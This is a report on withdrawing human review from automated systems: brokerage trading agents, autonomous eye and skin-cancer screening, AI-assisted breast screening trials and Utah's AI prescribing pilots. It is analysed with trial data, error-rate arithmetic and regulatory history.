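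An accident outside the brokerage industry shows how little time a person may have to intervene. On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X but sent everything in its crypto wallet, about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. An OpenAI employee had built it days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder.

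Finder concludes that the usual precautions would not have stopped the transfer. That is true of a notification or an off switch, which depend on someone reacting within seconds, but it seems wrong about a cap on the size of transfers or a required approval, since either would have taken effect before the money moved. Of the products in the table, Coinbase for Agents offers the closest equivalent, a cap on trade size. Robinhood's agents can't transfer cryptocurrency, so they could not have made this mistake, but they could still sell a whole holding when the customer meant to sell a small part of it.

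There is little evidence yet about how often agents make such errors at brokerages. Three investors told the Wall Street Journal that they had suffered no major losses and had not seen their agents go rogue. One of them valued his agent for having no emotions. But three users are too few to establish an error rate. The article also cites a working paper in which AI models recommended concentrated portfolios of expensive, much-publicised stocks. These portfolios did not appear to beat passive benchmarks.

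### FINRA, Congress and the SEC

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, set out the risks on 27 January 2026, before most of these products existed. According to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), FINRA warned that agents may act without meaningful human validation or exceed their authority. Their reasoning can be hard to reconstruct afterwards, and they may disclose or misuse sensitive data. General-purpose agents may lack financial expertise, and a badly designed objective could produce results that harm investors. FINRA added that greater autonomy may amplify the familiar problems of bias and invented facts.

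The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA's 2026 oversight report also recommended that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where the agents need human oversight. The January discussion concerned agents that brokers themselves were trying out. A customer's own agent is a harder case, because the broker can call it a third party's tool and decline to supervise it.

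Seven House Democrats, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the chairman of the SEC 13 questions about this in a letter of 23 June. They asked whether the SEC had approved any of the launches, whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any of its legal duties, and whether agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way at once.

The letter asked for answers by 31 July. Finder had found no report of a public reply by late August, and none seems to have appeared since. In October the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told investment advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" on AI, according to *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026). He was not answering the letter, but his remark suggests that detailed rules may not come soon.

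### One step or the next of many

For an individual customer, this change happened in a single step. Robinhood's earlier assistant needed the customer's approval before it traded, which is level 5 on the scale of levels of automation. A customer who tells the agent not to ask is notified only after the trade, which is level 7. This skips level 6, where the customer would have a limited time to veto the trade.

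AI agents let private investors trade without approving each trade, as professional firms began doing years earlier. Those firms replaced approval with limits required by regulators and dedicated staff who monitor the systems, while private investors get a cap equal to their deposit and a phone message they may read hours later.

Robinhood's expansion also looks gradual. The company let agents trade shares in May and added options and cryptocurrency over the following months, and continuous trading is still to come. It said at launch that more kinds of asset would follow, but named no error rate or other result that agents had to achieve first, so this was not a staged reduction. It was not drift either, because the company announced the changes, and the approval default in September added oversight. Drift could still occur among customers who keep approvals on but stop reading what they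 approve, as some users of other AI agents may already do. None of the platforms appears to have published how many customers leave approvals on, or how often those customers reject a trade.

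## Eye and skin checks: software that clears patients without a clinician

Medical regulators usually ask for evidence of a program's error rate, whereas Robinhood named no error rate that its trading agents had to meet before it gave them more freedom. Two medical programs now clear patients without a clinician looking at their images. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, has worked without a specialist since it went on sale in the United States in 2018. DERM assesses skin lesions that a family doctor suspects may be cancer. English hospitals first had a dermatologist check every case that DERM called benign, but some later dropped the check.

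In both programs, no clinician reviews the reassuring results. Patients with a suspicious result still see a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. A patient whom the software wrongly clears is not examined again until the next routine test, or until they notice a problem and come back.

### IDx-DR and its trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. US family doctors normally refer diabetic patients to an eye specialist for regular examinations, but fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). With the IDx-DR software, the family doctor's staff photograph the retinas. The patient goes to a specialist if the software detects more than mild disease, and otherwise repeats the test in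 12 months.

IDx, the company Abràmoff founded to develop the software, ran the trial at ten primary care sites and enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Staff at each site took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same eyes, along with a scan of the retina's layers. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. Participants had this second set of images taken whatever the software reported, so the trial could count the cases the software missed.

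| Software's result | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts found mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Repeat the test in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the software caught 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). Both results exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%, which the company had discussed beforehand with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. About 4% of the patients it cleared had disease that called for a referral, though the figure should be lower in an ordinary clinic because the trial recruited extra patients who were likely to have it. The software caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form.

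These figures exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. For 40 of them the expert grading was incomplete, and for 33 the software rejected the photographs as too poor in quality. Ten of those 33 had the disease. If the software had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which Abràmoff and colleagues say would still have passed the trial's statistical test.

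The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. According to MIT Technology Review's *FDA approves AI-powered diagnostic that doesn’t need a doctor’s help* (2018), it was the first device to give a screening decision without a specialist interpreting the image, and this change happened in one step.

It is less clear that patients lost much oversight. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught only 33% to 73% of cases when measured against the same expert grading, and many patients had never seen an ophthalmologist. In a trial summarised in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous software raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. But a specialist can notice diseases that the software doesn't look for. IDx-DR cleared six of the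 11 trial participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

### Substantial equivalence and the billing code

Makers of most new moderate-risk medical devices get them onto the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question. IDx-DR had no predicate, so the FDA assessed it through its "de novo" route, which creates a new category of device and sets requirements for later devices in that category. Other makers could then name IDx-DR as their predicate. They still had to show that their software was accurate, but they no longer had to persuade the FDA to accept a result that no specialist had read.

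EyeArt, a rival product, received clearance in 2020. It had achieved 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity in its trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another product, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has tested a handheld successor. Its camera takes one image per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. If each new product is cleared as equivalent to an earlier one, the standard could in principle fall a little each time. Trials that compare products with expert graders guard against this, because they test how well each product detects the disease as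 well as how it compares with its predecessor.

Clinics also needed a way to get paid. US doctors bill insurers using codes that the American Medical Association maintains, and the older codes for reading retinal photographs remotely were written for photographs read by a person. In 2021 the association introduced code 92229, for retinal imaging that software analyses and reports on the spot. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, set a national price for it the following year.

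The manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. That is a small part of US primary care, and the count does not show how many patients those clinics test. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for the software's readings, which the review calls exceptional. The trading platforms, by contrast, leave customers to bear their agents' losses.

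### DERM's second readers

In England, a family doctor who suspects skin cancer urgently refers the patient to a hospital. Traditionally, a consultant dermatologist saw each of these patients in person, but many hospitals now have dermatologists assess photographs instead. DERM, software made by the London company Skin Analytics, is used before that assessment. A photographer or healthcare assistant photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM assigns it to one of seven classes, from melanoma to benign. If a lesion is probably harmless but also crosses the threshold for melanoma, DERM labels it melanoma. A patient qualifies for discharge only if DERM has assessed every lesion and labelled them all benign. It can't assess some lesions, such as those under nails or hidden by hair or tattoos.

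*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of DERM at two hospital trusts between July 2021 and October 2022. Skin Analytics staff co-wrote the paper. A consultant dermatologist working with the company read every case that DERM marked for discharge and could overturn the decision. By the end of the period, DERM's certification did not require this second read.

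| Software version and trust | Discharges DERM proposed | Overturned by the second reader | Cancers found among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
| Older, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
| Newer, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| Newer, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |

The second readers clearly did more than agree with the software, but most of their caution turned out to be unnecessary. In 1,783 second reads with the newer version, they found no cancer that DERM had missed.

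A hospital department in north-west England had a different experience with DERM from November 2024. Dermatologists there reviewed 311 cases that DERM had been able to assess, which led to the diagnosis of four cancers that DERM had called benign (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). Three were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

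### Certification and NICE's conditions

European law sorts medical devices into classes by the harm they could do, and devices in higher classes get closer scrutiny before sale. DERM started in class I, the lowest. In June 2022 it gained a British class IIa certificate. By May 2025 it had a European mark in class III, the highest, and that mark covers its use without a clinician's review.

Hospitals may use a device once it is certified, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether they should. NICE's draft guidance recommended more research before hospitals used DERM. After objections and an appeal, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allowed hospitals to use it for three years while the company collects more evidence. Patients with black or brown skin must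 still have a second read, because few patients in DERM's studies had dark skin.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting by having a clinician give a second read for every patient, then moving to autonomous use once there is "local confidence" in how they are using the software. This resembles a staged reduction in oversight, but it sets no threshold for ending the second reads. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests a second read for "an agreed number of interactions" but doesn't give the number, so one hospital could stop after 100 cases and another after 5,000.

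The conditions are also looser than they first appear. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that only the company has to collect evidence, and that they can treat NICE's safety measures as guidance to consider locally. Until March 2026, NICE classed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading photographs as essential evidence. It now classes the comparison as supporting evidence, and rates the existing evidence on this as good but indirect.

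### The argument about capacity

English hospitals don't have enough dermatologists. NICE cites a 2021 report that counted 659 consultants in post and 159 full-time vacancies. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. In 2023/24, 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people referred urgently did not get a diagnosis or an all-clear within the 28-day standard, according to NHS England. In comments to NICE, Skin Analytics said that a specialist takes at least seven years to train. NHS England argued in its comments that only automated use can really reduce the work of initial assessments, because the staff who assess photographs would otherwise be seeing the patients in person.

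The cost of a second read can be estimated from NICE's figures. If DERM assesses 10,000 patients, 600 of whom have cancer, and clears 3,000, it misses 30 cancers at 95% sensitivity. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity to about 98%, which would cut the missed cancers to 12. The 3,000 extra readings would catch 18 cancers, or one for about every 167 readings. The company charges £17 per reading, so each extra cancer caught would cost about £2,800.

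If second readers overturn 40% of the proposed discharges, they also send 1,200 people on to hospital dermatologists. Those appointments delay other patients, some of whom have cancer. Skin Analytics told NICE that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are in patients on non-urgent waiting lists. The best argument for letting the software discharge patients on its own is therefore that the second read may cause more missed or late cancers elsewhere than it prevents.

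It is uncertain whether autonomy would free enough time to matter. NICE's clinical experts said that many patients whom DERM clears still have a skin condition that needs treatment, so they may join the non-urgent list instead. They also worried that DERM recognises only a few types of harmless lesion, whereas a dermatologist could often give a diagnosis at the first appointment. NICE also noted that an efficient service in which dermatologists read photographs might save many of the same appointments.

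The British Association of Dermatologists (2021) welcomed properly regulated uses of AI in its position statement, but later criticised the use of AI for urgent skin referrals. In its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022), Skin Analytics accused the association of inaccuracies and of taking a position without informing itself. Earnshaw and colleagues raise an objection that applies even when a doctor stays involved. DERM's exact diagnosis matched the biopsy in only 28.6% of the cases they checked, so displaying it could mislead the dermatologist who sees the patient next. They suggest showing only whether a lesion is probably malignant, premalignant or benign.

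### Results without a second read

Thomas and a team from two hospital sites presented the largest set of results from autonomous use at a dermatology conference in Vienna that ended on 3 October 2026. They reported on 8,391 patients, 86% of whom consented to a decision by software alone, according to HealthDay (2026). DERM classed 37% of patients at one site and 32% at the other as suitable for discharge. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were discharged on its decision, which implies between 2,100 and 2,600 people.

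The team estimated that this saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with seeing patients in person. Biopsies were also less common, at 26% to 29% of patients compared with 43%. False negatives were "rare", and the team identified no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". HealthDay's report gives neither the number of false negatives nor the length of the follow-up, so it is hard to judge how reassuring these results are. A short follow-up could miss skin cancers, which can grow for months or years before a patient seeks help again.

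### Missed cancers among patients discharged unseen

A biopsy can show that a lesion DERM flagged was harmless, but patients whom DERM clears don't get one, so a missed cancer is recorded only if the patient comes back and someone connects the new diagnosis to the old image. Researchers call this verification bias. In the 2021–22 data, Thomas and colleagues counted a discharged lesion as a miss only if the patient returned with it within six months.

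The bias can be large. In the example of 10,000 patients, DERM flags 570 of the 600 cancers and misses 30. If only six of those 30 patients return within six months, the records include only 576 cancers, and DERM's sensitivity appears to be 99% (570 of 576) instead of 95% (570 of 600).

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports company monitoring data indicating that DERM has a sensitivity of about 98% and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer. The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 94% of urgent referrals don't have cancer. Studies that biopsy every lesion avoid the bias that comes from biopsying only some. In one such study by company researchers, a version called DERM+ caught 93.7% of melanomas, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026). Doctors had already picked those lesions for biopsy,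 so the lesions were probably harder to classify than the average referral.

A second read partly solves the problem by giving each proposed discharge an independent opinion. A hospital that withdraws it loses a safeguard and its quickest way of finding out how often the software is wrong. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes the same point about eye screening, where autonomy improves access "at the cost of any continual feedback signal". Eye patients at least repeat the test after a year, while skin patients are advised to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes.

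Linking records to a cancer registry would find many of the missing cases. NICE names England's national cancer registry as a possible source of data. A hospital would keep a list of everyone DERM had discharged, match it against the registry each year, and check whether any new skin cancer was in the same place as the original lesion. This would find cancers in patients who had moved or gone to another hospital, but not cancers that nobody had diagnosed. It is also slow, and by the time five years of results are in, the company may have replaced the version of DERM that made the decisions.

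A hospital could get an earlier answer by picking 10% of DERM's proposed discharges at random and having dermatologists assess them without knowing what the software decided. In the example, that is 300 of the 3,000 cleared patients, and the sample should contain about three of the 30 missed cancers. If the dermatologists found no cancers in the 300, the hospital could be about 95% confident that DERM had missed cancer in fewer than 1% of discharges. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 checks that found no cancer. Dermatologists also miss some cancers in photographs, so an expert panel, which NICE preferred in its original evidence plan, would be more reliable than a single reader.

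These checks matter more as DERM spreads. All 18 NHS trusts in South East England are due to start using it from autumn 2026, extending it to another 9 million people, according to Stanciuc. In June Skin Analytics (2026) announced a version certified for autonomous use with an ordinary smartphone and no special lens, which a pharmacy could offer. Someone cleared in a pharmacy may never have been referred to a hospital, so the pharmacy or the company would have to keep a record that could be matched to a later cancer diagnosis.

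## Breast screening: replacing one of two human readers

When a hospital drops the second read of DERM's results, no doctor looks at the patients whom DERM clears. Some breast screening programmes have reduced human review less, going from two human readers to one. Researchers have tested this change unusually well, in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women that counted the cancers that screening missed.

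### What double reading costs

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. If they disagree or are unsure, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Germany the two radiologists read independently, and a head radiologist joins them to settle any suspicious case. In the Swedish region of Skåne the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion, so the second opinion is less independent.

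*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, so a second reading for 1,000 women takes 20 hours, or about 45 hours for each additional cancer. Radiologists spend nearly all of that time on normal images, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

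### How MASAI assigned the readers

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to read each image without these marks before viewing them.

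Lång and colleagues reported how cancers were distributed among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The software failed to score 306 of them. Two human readers examined these women's mammograms and detected no cancers.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
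| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The trial therefore kept the second reader for the 7% of women who had 85% of the detected cancers. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000, compared with the usual 5. The rate was 6.1, so they continued.

The full results are in two later papers, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

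| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. At 50 readings an hour, that would save about 970 hours of radiologists' time. But nobody measured the actual time, and a radiologist reading alone may take longer over each image. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost no increase in false alarms.

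The radiologists were told to recall women the software placed in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them, so they did not simply follow the software. On the five measures, the share of women whose images a person reviewed stayed at 100% and the radiologist kept the power to decide, but most women lost a second human opinion.

### Interval cancers and the meaning of "non-inferior"

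A higher detection rate does not prove that screening has improved, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding more of those leads to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group. None of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous, but some of the women with in situ cancers may still have had treatment they didn't need.

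Interval cancers are a better test. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The researchers could also use a cancer registry to count them and compare the two groups. The same method would find many of DERM's misses.

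The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the rates correspond to about 82 cases in that group and 93 in the other, so chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. "Non-inferior" means that the upper end of this range is below a limit chosen before the trial, in this case 20% more. The new method could still be worse, and an 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened.

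Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% limit by considering both reading workload and interval cancers. The limit is therefore partly a judgement about how many missed cancers the saved labour would justify, and a country with plenty of radiologists could reasonably choose a stricter one.

Sensitivity rose significantly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the calculation counts only interval cancers as misses. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers but had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, even if all 76 were harmless. More reassuringly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

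Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of readers' mistakes. According to Lång and colleagues, only 20% to 30% show highly suspicious signs when radiologists re-examine the previous mammogram. Two careful readers would also have missed many of the rest, so a moderate rise in avoidable misses could be hard to detect in the total number of interval cancers.

MASAI both removed a reader and gave the remaining one help from the software, so it supports replacing most second readings with this software, but not simply dropping them. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Results could be worse in a programme with less experienced staff.

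### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose when to use AI

A larger German study, PRAIM, kept two radiologists for every woman and added software from the company Vara. The main analysis in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged more than half the examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination the software had rated highly suspicious, it displayed a warning prompting the radiologist to look again. Vara employees were among the authors.

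Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, which made the groups hard to compare. Some used it for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked features such as synchronised zoom. Suppose the AI tags 600 of 1,000 women as normal and all six cancers are among the other 400. If radiologists use the AI viewer for the 600 and for half of the 400, the AI group has three cancers among 800 women and the control group has three among 200. Even if the AI didn't affect anyone's reading, the AI group would have a far lower detection rate.

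Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis when they learned of this behaviour. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it, given the software's tag and the pair of radiologists.

| Rate per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
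| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, so the finding on recalls depends on the statistical model. The researchers tested the method on a comparison where AI should have had no effect and found almost none, which is reassuring. But the model may have left out some of radiologists' reasons for choosing a viewer.

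The warnings helped some women. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were also right.

In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds in the AI viewer on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. This difference would be an example of drift if the tag itself led radiologists to hurry, but normal images are probably quicker to read anyway, and the study could not time the control group.

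### The Danish programme

The Capital Region of Denmark adopted AI in its regular service on 18 November 2021, while MASAI was still enrolling women. For low-risk images, the software is the first reader and one radiologist is the second. If they disagree, the case goes on a list for consensus, and a radiologist always makes the decision. Two radiologists still read all the other images. According to slides by Vejborg (2026), who helped evaluate the programme, the region started with images scoring below 36 out of 100 and extended the arrangement to the whole low-risk group on 3 May 2022.

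Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared 60,751 women screened before AI was introduced with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after. With AI, about 70% of screenings had only one human reader, and the reading workload fell by 33.5%, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

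These results show that the arrangement can work outside a trial. They are weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement, because the women screened, the staff or other parts of the service may also have changed between the two periods. They don't include interval cancers, so they can't show whether the single reader missed more cancers.

### From an added reader to no reader

AI could take over more of the reading in several steps. The most cautious is to add it to the two radiologists, as the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD did with 55,581 women. Because both radiologists still assessed every woman, the researchers could only estimate the results of replacing one of them with AI. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist with AI would have found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

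| Step | Radiologists per image | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI joins two radiologists | Two | ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM |
| AI replaces the second radiologist for lower-risk images | One for most, two for the rest | MASAI's randomised comparison, including interval cancers, and the Danish before-and-after study |
| AI replaces the second radiologist for every image | One | ScreenTrustCAD's comparison within the same women |
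| AI alone clears low-risk images | None for most | Estimates from images that radiologists also read |

The case for letting AI clear low-risk images alone is that radiologists find very few cancers in them. In MASAI, radiologists read about 5,000 low-risk examinations for each cancer they found, which would take roughly 100 hours. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a Spanish programme in which software rated 66% of examinations low-risk, and those examinations contained one of the 108 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal in PRAIM, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Detection was 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything.

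This step would still go beyond the evidence. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in PRAIM's "normal" examinations, and that screening would have missed them if no radiologist had read the images. The estimates also leave out cancers that the radiologists overlooked. In earlier studies of the software version used in MASAI, more than half of interval cancers came from images that scored 9 or below, although a radiologist might not have seen those cancers either. Only a trial that left low-risk images unread and then counted interval cancers could measure the difference. Such a trial would also face what Lång and colleagues call the ethical and legal uncertainties of using AI as the only reader.

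National programmes are considering the earlier steps. England is testing whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images, in a trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. A specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. In Norway, minutes from the public health institute, FHI (2026), record a draft plan to introduce AI into the national programme's reading process. A consultation draft from the health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, recommends developing the use of AI in the existing programme.

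A series of well-run trials could still allow a large rise in interval cancers if each one compared the new step only with the step before. If each trial allowed a rise of up to 20%, two steps could raise interval cancers by up to 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44) without either trial failing. Programmes can avoid this by comparing every new step with reading by two radiologists, but that becomes harder once they no longer have enough radiologists to provide it.

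### What a 20-month trial can show about readers

MASAI is good evidence that a programme can safely reduce review if it keeps the second reader where errors are most likely, has a point at which it can stop, and counts missed cancers afterwards. But the trial enrolled women for only 20 months, and its design kept radiologists in practice at reading without AI. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide, with equal odds, whether to read images with or without AI. Radiologists in a programme that uses AI for everyone would lose that regular practice, so any loss of skill might appear only after years.

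Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time. The increase in detection was 20% at the interim analysis and 29% at the end of the trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the software and trusted it more. Greater trust helps when the score is right, but a later experiment found that wrong scores can mislead even experienced radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues also note that their data come from a learning phase and that radiologists' behaviour may change.

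The MASAI team planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test updated software on images with known outcomes. A screening programme could use a similar archive to test its radiologists each year by having them read old images without AI. If they began to miss cancers that they or their predecessors had once found, the programme would know before the interval cancers appeared.

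## Prescribing in Utah: physician review withdrawn on a schedule

The Swedish breast screening trial kept a second reader for the riskiest images and set in advance a detection rate at which it could stop. Utah also planned to withdraw human review in stages, but defined the stages mainly by the number of cases. Doctronic's software has renewed prescriptions there for people with chronic conditions since December 2025, and Nolla Health's app has written first prescriptions for acne since October 2026. In both pilots, physicians start by approving every prescription, then review prescriptions after the software has sent them, and finally check only a sample.

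### What Utah waived

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can exempt a company from particular state rules while it tests a product. The regulator of the relevant profession must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an exemption lasts up to 12 months at first, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time for any reason.

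Doctronic's exemption dates from October 2025. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Utah's licensing division promises not to treat the software's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice and relaxes several telehealth rules. It also promises not to discipline a physician who has no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

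That last promise matters because the office tells the public that a physician's name on each prescription means there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". Patients can still sue, but the physician no longer risks losing their licence, and that risk gives prescribers a strong reason to check. Patients are still better protected than the trading platforms' customers, because the office requires companies to insure themselves or buy malpractice cover for the AI and forbids them to disclaim liability broadly.

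### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and looks them up in Surescripts, a national prescription network, in case a doctor has since changed them. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the patient may be having a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The fee was $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

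The list of eligible drugs had about 190 entries, from vitamin D and blood pressure tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It left out controlled substances and injections. The software can't change a dose or start a new drug, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician.

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every prescription beforehand | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients, with two physicians approving each prescription |
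| Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physicians review a sample afterwards | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |

The change to Doctronic's first stage was important. If patients had requested all the listed drugs equally often, the original 250 cases would have included about three renewals of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban combined. Physicians would have stopped approving blood thinners in advance based on the software's record with other drugs. The original list sorts drugs into at least nine classes, so if the new groups match them, physicians will approve at least 2,250 renewals before the first stage ends for every drug. The state also removed the headache drug butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

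### Five months of results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah published from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software sent the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases.

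For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals. Physicians accepted about 655 of these and queried about 65. In the second stage, those 65 prescriptions would reach a pharmacy before any physician could ask for the missing information. Some of the queries may have been unnecessary, and most patients would probably not have been harmed. According to an earlier page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated all the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". By then, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident.

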